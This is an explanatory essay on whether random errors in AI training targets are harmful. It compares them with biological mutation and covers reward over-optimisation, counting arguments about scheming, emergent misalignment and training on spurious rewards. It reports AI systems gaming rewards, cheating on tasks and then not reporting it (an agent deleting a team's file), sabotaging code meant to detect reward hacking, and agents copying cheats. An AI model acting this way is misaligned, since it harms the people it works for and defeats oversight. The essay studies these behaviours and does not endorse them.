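The proof places the spike at the worst state, but a random error could affect any state. Suppose an error gives one of the four railway settings, chosen at random, the highest possible rating. A strong optimiser will choose that setting, and the setting's true utility will average 0.5, the same as setting the switches at random. One error in four overrates the setting that was already best and does no harm.

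An underestimate does much less damage. Even if the system underestimates the best setting, it chooses the next best, which has a true utility of 0.7. If there are 1,000 outcomes and only one is best, underestimating a random outcome can do harm only once in 1,000 times, whereas overestimating one by enough that the system chooses it does harm 999 times in 1,000.

The argument from mutations predicts this kind of asymmetry, which also depends on starting near an optimum. If the objective already scores the crash highest, adding an even higher spike at a random setting will improve the outcome three times in four.

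Cross and colleagues stress that these proofs show such objectives exist, not how likely they are. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training could produce. An obvious candidate is a simplicity prior, which halves a function's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. A program needs extra bits to describe the spike's location and height, and if it needs 40, the spiked version is about a trillion times less likely than the accurate one.

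However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a single short command for the spiked function. The accurate function might then need a longer program that calls the spiked function and removes the spike, which would make the spiked function more probable than the accurate one. Cross and colleagues point out that choosing the right language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as you like. A contrived language is no reason to expect spikes in practice. But the evidence that machine learning favours simple functions doesn't settle whether spikes are likely until someone works out what counts as simple for a particular training process.

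### Noise that wastes effort and noise that defeats it

An objective might also be a little wrong about everything. Suppose each option's true utility is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy score adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. Among 1,000 options, the highest true utility averages about 3.2. The highest proxy score averages about 4.6, but on average half of that is error, so choosing by the proxy yields a true utility of about 2.3. Choosing at random yields 0 on average.

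*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions. The fraction of a high score that comes from true utility equals true utility's share of the total variance. If the error has four times the variance of true utility, only a fifth of the winning score is real, and the gain from 1,000 options falls to about 1.45. But the share is never negative, so independent noise of this kind reduces the gain from searching harder, but searching harder always helps. With the original error, choosing from a million options instead of 1,000 raises the gain from 2.3 to about 3.4.

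The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. One example is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance as the earlier error. The table gives the average true utility of options with a given proxy score.

| Proxy score | True utility with normal error | True utility with heavy-tailed error |
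|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

At a score of 3, the two proxies are equally good. A score of 20 could come from very high true utility, a very large error, or some of each. If the error is normally distributed, the most likely explanation is equal amounts of each. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is by far the most likely explanation, so the option is probably an ordinary one. Searching harder then finds options with higher scores but lower true utility.

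Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of options above a threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises, so the system does no better or worse than random choice. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though it is much milder than the catastrophe that Cross and colleagues define.

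They focus mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots to be helpful. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, hoping to stay where the reward model is reliable. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become than it was under the original chatbot, averaged over the trained chatbot's outputs.

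With heavy-tailed error, this penalty gives little protection. Suppose the original chatbot's outputs have the heavy-tailed error in the table. A new version could behave like the original except that one in 1,000 of its responses has an error above 1,000. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.014. If instead one in a million responses has an error above a million, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.00003. With normal error, the same gain requires a divergence of at least 0.56. A chatbot with heavy-tailed error could therefore reach a very high average score with almost no divergence from the original, and without becoming any more useful.

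Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models and found little sign of them. The scores of text from an ordinary chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the ones they found were so improbable that using the best of them in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by about 0.02 with a divergence of about 13. They warn that other sources of reward may be different. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed.

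Even without heavy tails, a proxy can stop working if its errors depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but has normally distributed, zero-mean noise for options with a true utility between −1 and 1. A hard enough search almost always selects one of these middling options with a large positive error, so the chosen option's true utility can't get much above 1 however many options there are.

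None of these noisy proxies leaves people worse off than random choice would. A proxy does that only if high scores coincide with low true utility. This happens when goals compete for resources, because the system raises what the proxy measures by taking resources from what the proxy leaves out. It also happens when the proxy gives a very high score to a bad outcome.

### What a random outcome is worth

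If the error in an objective is a randomly placed spike or is heavy-tailed, a strong optimiser in effect chooses an outcome at random. How bad this is depends on the options. If they are 1,000 ordinary responses from a chatbot, the result is an ordinary response. But a system that could bring about almost any physically possible state would be choosing mostly among arrangements of matter that are worth nothing to anyone.

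Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, illustrate this difference by comparing a humanoid robot with random, untrained behaviour to a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward. The first falls over and does nothing, while the second reorganises the world to achieve something arbitrary. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but the second is dangerous because it is competent.

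The paper proves that bad proxies exist, and also that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. D is the gap between the performance that designers would accept and what a system would achieve by maximising a random reward. For each outcome, a capable system has some chance of bringing it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

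For example, suppose the acceptable level is 0.5 and the figure for a random reward is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits (half a gigabyte) if p is one in a billion, and at least half a terabyte if p is one in a trillion. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers for real systems. They suggest that describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, since nobody knows in advance which ones will be attainable.

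The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Evidence that one peaceful and prosperous city is good would then have no bearing on whether a slightly different one is good. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with identical rewards, but the clusters still have to be independent of each other. Machine learning works by generalising from some cases to similar ones, so the assumption largely rules out the most obvious way a modest amount of data could make an objective safe. Nearly every proxy is disastrous when a capable enough system optimises it, if human values have no pattern that a system could learn. But they probably have a good deal of pattern, and the theorem doesn't establish how much information is enough in that case. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information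 can do some good if the system optimises it only weakly.

### Measured over-optimisation

Experiments on learned rewards have found the rise and fall that several of these models predict. Gao and colleagues used the scores of a large reward model as the true ("gold") reward, because asking people to judge enough responses would be expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of the large model's labels. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

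In both cases, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward R follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold rewards, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

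The formulas also imply that optimising a slightly wrong reward past the peak still gives better results than no optimisation, until the gold reward falls back to its starting level. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Suppose that the peak comes at n = 1,000. If the formula still holds that far out, the language model would have to write about 50 billion responses to each question before the chosen one was, on average, no better than its first attempt. For reinforcement learning, the return to the starting level comes at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, which training can reach with far less computation.

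Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, since it only reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that the errors depend on true utility and that the responses the proxy overrates tend to be bad.

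Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only flaw.

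*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how the peak depends on the amount of data. The team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for a straight line. The pattern persisted when the team added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

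This growth is very slow. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as much data, the full range in the experiment, would raise it by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. The number of comparisons limits how good a response the system can identify, and once the KL divergence passes roughly ln M, further search adds nothing. In that model the gold reward levels off instead of falling, because the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data. A real reward model is not guaranteed to be the best possible estimate, and the formula for the peak doesn't predict how far the gold reward drops beyond it. Both teams also treat a model's scores as the truth in their experiments, so their results leave out any difference between those scores and what people want.

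## Whether the errors in an AI's goals are random

Mutations are random only in a limited sense. A mutation that would protect bacteria from an antibiotic doesn't become more likely because they need it. But some kinds of mutation are much more common than others, whatever their effects. Some kinds of error in an AI's goals could likewise be more common than others. Unlike mutations, these errors could also tend systematically towards good outcomes or away from them.

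### Uneven but undirected

Each of DNA's four letters can change into any of the other three. One of these changes, called a transition, substitutes a letter of similar chemical shape, and the other two are called transversions. If all changes were equally likely, two-thirds would be transversions, but in ordinary *E. coli* about 45% are.

*Shifts in mutation spectra enhance access to beneficial mutations* (Sane, Diwan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that changed this bias by deleting a DNA repair gene, which left a strain that produces mostly transversions. The researchers compared 79 descendants of this strain, each with a single new mutation, with 80 single mutants of the ordinary strain in 16 growth media. On average, 36% of the altered strain's mutations were beneficial, compared with 28% of the ordinary strain's.

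Both shares are far above the 0.5–3% found in dengue virus and the bacterial enzyme. The team counted a mutation as beneficial if it raised the growth rate by more than 5%, and acknowledges that faster growth might not always help in direct competition. The difference between the strains is more reliable than either share, because the team measured both strains the same way. The team also checked other explanations for the difference. The altered strain started out less fit in only three of the 16 media, so it didn't simply have more room to improve. When the team compared 19 mutations in both strains, their effects were similar in all but one medium.

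In the team's simulations, reducing or reversing a long-standing mutation bias helped by allowing kinds of mutation that had rarely occurred in the population. Introducing a bias into a population that had none made no difference, on average, to the share of beneficial mutations. The experiment only partly fits this account, because the simulations predict an advantage in every medium and the altered strain lacked one in some.

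A loose parallel in AI would be a company that has spent years adjusting the weights in a rating scheme but has never changed who does the rating. A random change to the choice of raters might then be more likely to help than a random change to the weights.

Unevenness alone, then, doesn't make changes more harmful. A lean towards or away from the optimum does matter, and Fisher's model shows how much. Suppose that an objective is at a distance d from the optimum and that errors have a typical length r. Let b be the average distance that an error moves the objective directly away from the optimum, so that b is negative if errors lean towards it. The average squared distance after an error is

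d² + 2db + r².

If b is zero, this is d² + r², as in the original model, and the average error does harm. With d = 1 and r = 0.2, a b of −0.02 cancels that harm, which is a lean towards the optimum of only a tenth of the error's length. An equal lean away from the optimum doubles the harm. For an AI, the process that produces the errors may matter more than the geometry of the space they occur in.

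### Counting possible goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI's goals will end up far from human values. *IABIED Book Review* traces this conclusion to several beliefs, including that human values are a tiny target in the space of possible goals and that current training methods are too imprecise to hit it.

As an illustration, the book describes imaginary birds that care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. This preference seems as natural to them as the horror of murder does to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's preferences will be just as foreign to us, and that the chance that they match human ones is tiny whatever training method developers use.

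The book's argument that training is imprecise starts with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave people a taste for sweetness, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories. The book then describes a hypothetical chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users. Once Mink is powerful enough to get whatever it likes best, it might choose strings of gibberish, because nothing in training ruled out that preference.

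Yudkowsky also describes the idea in terms of mutation, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky says that if someone begins to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI creates by following the mutated definition "falls off rapidly". This example is close to the asymmetry claim, since it starts from a correct objective and changes it blindly.

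The claim about small targets treats an AI's goal as a draw from the whole space of possible goals, whereas a mutation is a step from a particular starting point. If goals were drawn this way, the quality of the training target wouldn't matter, just as a parent's fitness doesn't affect its offspring's in the house-of-cards model. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether training resembles such a draw.

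Arguments like this are called counting arguments. Carlsmith gives one in a report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, but an AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, claiming only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility therefore deserves real weight.

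Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that parallel reasoning leads to the false conclusion that training should produce networks that only memorise their training data. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises can do almost anything on other inputs, so far more functions memorise than generalise.

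One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 right, and almost all of them are useless on other sums. Yet trained networks do generalise. Networks that generalise badly are also possible, since researchers have deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on their training data and hardly better than chance on new data. These lay close to a network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

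Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay that makes a similar criticism, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle. "A random goal" is just as ambiguous until someone specifies how training selects goals.

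One commenter on the essay argues that friendly goals are rare on almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless the division includes detailed information about people. The essay's author replies with an example from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution still produces clever animals with legs because selection favours legs. It remains uncertain how hard it is to build a training process that favours goals compatible with human survival.

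The commenter is right that good goals need an explanation. But training supplies detailed information about people, through human writing and human ratings, so I think the rarity of good goals among all possible goals is weak evidence of how rare they are among trained systems.

The success of generalisation has limits too. Researchers spent decades finding methods that generalise well, and they test networks mostly on cases that resemble the training data. *IABIED Book Review* gives an example of a failure on unfamiliar cases. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed it.

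CoinRun supports part of each side's case. The AI learned the wrong goal, and nothing in its training could have revealed the mistake. But the goal was hardly a random draw from all possible goals. "Go to the end of the level" was simple and understandable, and it matched the right goal in every training level.

Katja Grace's essay on whether values are complex and fragile supports the optimistic case with the example of faces. AI systems that learn to generate faces from examples don't leave out the nostrils. In terms of the formula above, Grace expects learning to produce errors that keep a goal close to the target. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's mutated specification, because changing a byte at random can delete a whole component of happiness, but a model trained on thousands of examples has had each component corrected many times.

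Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Carlsmith also quotes, that goals differ from beliefs in this respect. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and "reality hits back". No such failure corrects a goal that fits the training cases but departs from human values elsewhere. The distinction is sound, but it applies only to cases the feedback doesn't cover. Where there is feedback, a rating can correct a goal much as a failed prediction corrects a belief.

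Critics also question whether evolution is the right precedent. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. *IABIED Book Review* points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like evolution than this suggests, because the reward model guides the chatbot's learning much as the brain's evolved rewards guide a person's.

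### Would the argument condemn people too?

Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much. He summarises their argument as the claims that we can infer little from a mind's training or selection about what it will want in new circumstances, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Human descendants will also change through selection and learning so, in his view, if the argument is right, they too should end up with worthless aims and destroy anyone weaker.

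Some people answer that AI will change faster than human culture, or that human desires are less pliable. Hanson replies that culture can change values quickly and makes people quite pliable. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training predicts nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence AI only at the start.

A comment below the review defends the book by comparing values to an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can still improve an engine's design, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. On this view, people who love life protect human descendants by deliberately raising others who love it too.

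The comment answers Hanson's objection that the argument counts against all change, but only by making the argument depend on whether the change is random. Much cultural change isn't deliberate, as Hanson emphasises when he worries about cultural drift. But AI training is partly deliberate, because developers choose the data and the rewards and reject models that behave badly. Both processes fall somewhere between fully informed design and random change.

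The argument for fragility isn't specific to AI, so Carlsmith also applies it to differences between living people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of repeated perfect experiences, or of happiness inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of ruined futures. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each would then fill the universe with something the others consider nearly worthless.

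Carlsmith takes the argument to the absurd conclusion that you would have to distrust your future self as well, since your values may shift slightly when you read a book or fall in love. Neither he nor Yudkowsky endorses this conclusion. Carlsmith uses it to show that anyone who wants to avoid it needs a further premise.

People might be protected from each other because their values would converge if they thought carefully enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that no one has properly defended. Another possibility is that people's selfish wants are easily satisfied, which would leave most of the universe's resources for aims they share. If that protects people from each other, developers might be able to give an AI easily satisfied wants too.

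Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they gained complete control of it. If he is right, the future can still be valuable despite some differences between goals, even under very strong optimisation. But people share a biology and much of their culture, so the differences between them are evidence only about errors that stay within the range of human motives. An AI that learned from human writing may or may not make errors of that kind.

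### Errors that optimisation finds

The errors in an AI's behaviour won't be random even if the errors in its training target are. Suppose a target overrates one in 1,000 possible actions by enough to outscore any honest action. An agent that acts at random will choose an overrated action 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares 1,000 randomly chosen actions and takes the one with the highest score will do so 63% of the time, and one that compares 5,000 will do so more than 99% of the time.

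Reward hacking works this way. Belrose and Pope describe an example, though they don't seem to regard it as one. A hospital system generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that a wider search would find plans that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than make the system scheme against the hospital. This is a fair point about scheming, but patients who need surgery would still go without it.

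In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

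| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's article and the others from the tracker itself. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google DeepMind's models differ almost eightfold. Training on imperfect targets therefore doesn't lead to a fixed amount of cheating. The rates don't measure how much damage the cheating did, since a trivial shortcut counts the same as a destructive one.

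Cheating is hard to measure. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

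### Errors that occur together

Mutations at different places in a genome mostly arise independently, but experiments on language models suggest that errors in an AI's goals may not. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and proposals to enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

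In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The damage therefore came from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote the code.

Later work found the same pattern with other narrow faults. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. In a companion paper, the team found a direction in one model's internal activity associated with misaligned answers. Removing activity along that direction greatly reduced misalignment in other versions of the model, including ones trained on a different kind of bad advice.

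The leading explanation is that a language model has learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice is what a careless or malicious character would give, so training on it can make such characters more prominent in everything the model writes. That change may be easier to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters and shows that strengthening the pattern raises the rate of misaligned answers, while weakening it lowers the rate.

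Reward hacking can set off the same process. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated. This matches the result with the computer security class.

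These experiments show that one fault in a model can lead to many others, and reward hacking is a fault that training tends to produce without anyone choosing it. However, the researchers chose data with harmful implications, and harmless data of the same type did not have this effect, so the experiments don't show that any small change to a model's training is dangerous.

Errors can also spread between agents after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had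 also been empty.

In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If five agents each cheated independently 2% of the time, a majority of them would cheat on the same task only about once in 13,000 tasks, so a vote among them would be a good safeguard. If the agents copied each other, their cheating would not be independent, and a vote would be a poor safeguard. However, Vaid's agents were responding to what they had seen, which doesn't require any lasting change in their goals.

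### What shared directions would mean in Fisher's model

Even if many different faults move an AI along the same few directions, that doesn't support the conclusion that n, the number of traits in Fisher's model, is small for an AI and that random changes therefore have a good chance of helping. This is an inference from Fisher's model, and no experiment has tested it.

When an objective has 100 traits and is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, 16% of random steps of length 0.2 help. Training might instead be able to move the objective only forwards or backwards along a single line. If the line could point in any direction and the objective's shortfall is spread evenly over all 100 traits, the chance that a step helps is still 16%. The chance depends on how much of the shortfall lies along the line. Half of the steps help if all of it does, and none help if the objective is already at the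 best point on the line.

Developers work hard to make chatbots honest and considerate, so a chatbot is probably close to the best point on the scale from good character to bad, even if many of its other traits are poorly tuned. Most movement along that scale would do harm.

Shared directions also affect how errors add up. Suppose an objective is at the best point along some line, and 100 separate faults each move it by 0.02. If the faults point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the total movement is about 0.2. If they all point the same way along the line, the total is 2. Loss in Fisher's model is proportional to squared distance, so the faults do 100 times as much damage in the second case.

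Corrections could add up in the same way. The OpenAI researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned and restored its alignment by training it on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

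## Experiments that alter rewards and weights

Researchers have tested blind changes on AI systems directly, by altering either the reward a system learns from or the weights that determine its behaviour. Altering the reward is more like changing a training target, while altering the weights is more like changing a genome, because it changes the system itself. Most of these experiments measure how well a system performs a task, such as solving mathematics problems, and not whether its goals are good, so they are better evidence about competence than about values.

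### When the right reward isn't the best one

If a system perfectly optimises an exactly right objective, no change to that objective can improve the result. Real systems optimise imperfectly, and research that began around 2009 showed that a limited system can do better with a different reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and a fitness function, which measures how well the agent does by its designer's standard. The optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness. Even in simple problems, they found a range of rewards that worked better than the obvious one for the task.

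In an invented example of this, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door gives 1 point immediately, and the right door gives 10 points one step later. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it will choose the left door and earn 1 point, even though its reward is exactly right. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 points for entering the right door, the agent will choose that door and earn 10 points under the original reward.

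A random change can help this agent too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to add 2 to the immediate reward for the right door or subtract 2 from it. Half the time the agent switches to the right door and gains 9 points, and half the time nothing changes, so the average gain is 4.5. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the right door either way. The short-sighted agent gains only because its short-sightedness had made it choose the worse door. If the right door led to a loss of 10 points instead, the agent's original choice would be correct, and it would lose an average of 5.5 points from the same coin toss.

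Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, state the general conclusion that when agents are limited in their ability to achieve their goals, a designer can benefit from giving them goals that differ from the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the existence of such rewards "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources. The altered reward may suit a more capable agent poorly. For example, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places could help a weak agent find food it would otherwise miss, but a strong agent might keep exploring and neglect the food. A designer who chose a reward to compensate for an agent's weaknesses would have to reconsider it as the agent improved.

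These results show that better rewards exist, but they don't show that random changes usually find them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) searched for better rewards using genetic programming, a method close to mutation. It treats each candidate as a small program, randomly alters and recombines the programs, and keeps those that perform best. The success of such a search is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change, because it depends on the best candidates. The closest counterpart to a distribution of fitness effects would be a tally of how every altered reward compared with its parent.

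### Training on random rewards

In a more extreme experiment in 2025, Shao and colleagues trained some language models at mathematics with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were correct. For this kind of training, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

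Training on random rewards therefore worked better than no training but worse than training on the right target. However, models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from the model or the training procedure. One explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an output, typically to within 20% of its previous value. If the model gives a reasoning step a probability of 90%, clipping stops updates from lowering it below 72%, but the upper limit of 108% has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Random updates that would otherwise cancel out therefore leave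 a small drift towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style like computer code, and the drift may have strengthened that habit.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random or incorrect rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On a test the models hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

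A third group of researchers calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed the gains to how strong the model was to begin with. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

The prompts matter because they affect the baseline. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change their starting score. A model that starts with an artificially low score can raise it a lot without getting better at mathematics. Memorised answers are a good explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but they can't easily explain gains in models that haven't memorised the test.

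The effect also depends on how far the model's original training has progressed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained copies of models saved at different stages. Early copies barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but still gained little from random ones. Copies from a still later stage, called mid-training, were the only ones to reach high accuracy with random rewards as well, and only in some runs. A random reward seems to help only if the model already has the ability but doesn't use it reliably.

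False feedback can help even without training. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B real or spurious ratings of its attempts at a problem. Spurious ratings led to lower accuracy than real ones but higher accuracy than no ratings. According to the paper, this is because the model is usually wrong on hard questions, so a message that its answer is wrong is often true by luck and prompts it to think again.

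### How much noise a reward can contain

Most real rewards are neither perfect nor random. Suppose a checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If a checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of incorrect ones, more accurate answers earn more reward on average as long as t − f, known as Youden's J, is positive. For a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6, and raising the model's accuracy from 50% to 60% raises its average reward from 0.60 to 0.66. The checker's mistakes weaken the signal, so the model needs about 1/J², or 2.8, times as many answers to learn the same thing as it would with a perfect checker. When J is zero, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when J is negative, the reward favours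 wrong answers.

This fits the result from Aouad and colleagues, whose reward models followed the same pattern of improvement even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. It also explains why random errors in a training target may do much less harm than random mutations. Errors in separate ratings partly cancel as training averages over thousands of them, whereas a mutation affects its carrier every time.

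The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to make a mistake on any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it makes no mistakes except that it always accepts answers ending with a certain phrase, which the model initially uses once in 1,000 answers. The checker's overall error rate is then at most 0.1%, far below the 30% of incorrect answers accepted in the previous example. But a model that is right half the time can double its reward by always using the phrase, and its reward then no longer depends on solving the problems.

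*Checking the Checkers* likewise concludes that the structure of the errors matters, and adds that the outcome depends on the model. A model can't exploit a flaw if it never produces the answer that triggers it. Llama 3.1 8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting a flawed reward even after researchers primed it to do so. According to the review, whether noise merely slows learning or does lasting damage also depends partly on the training budget, limits on how far the model can move from its starting behaviour, and how much reward the model can earn without exploiting flaws.

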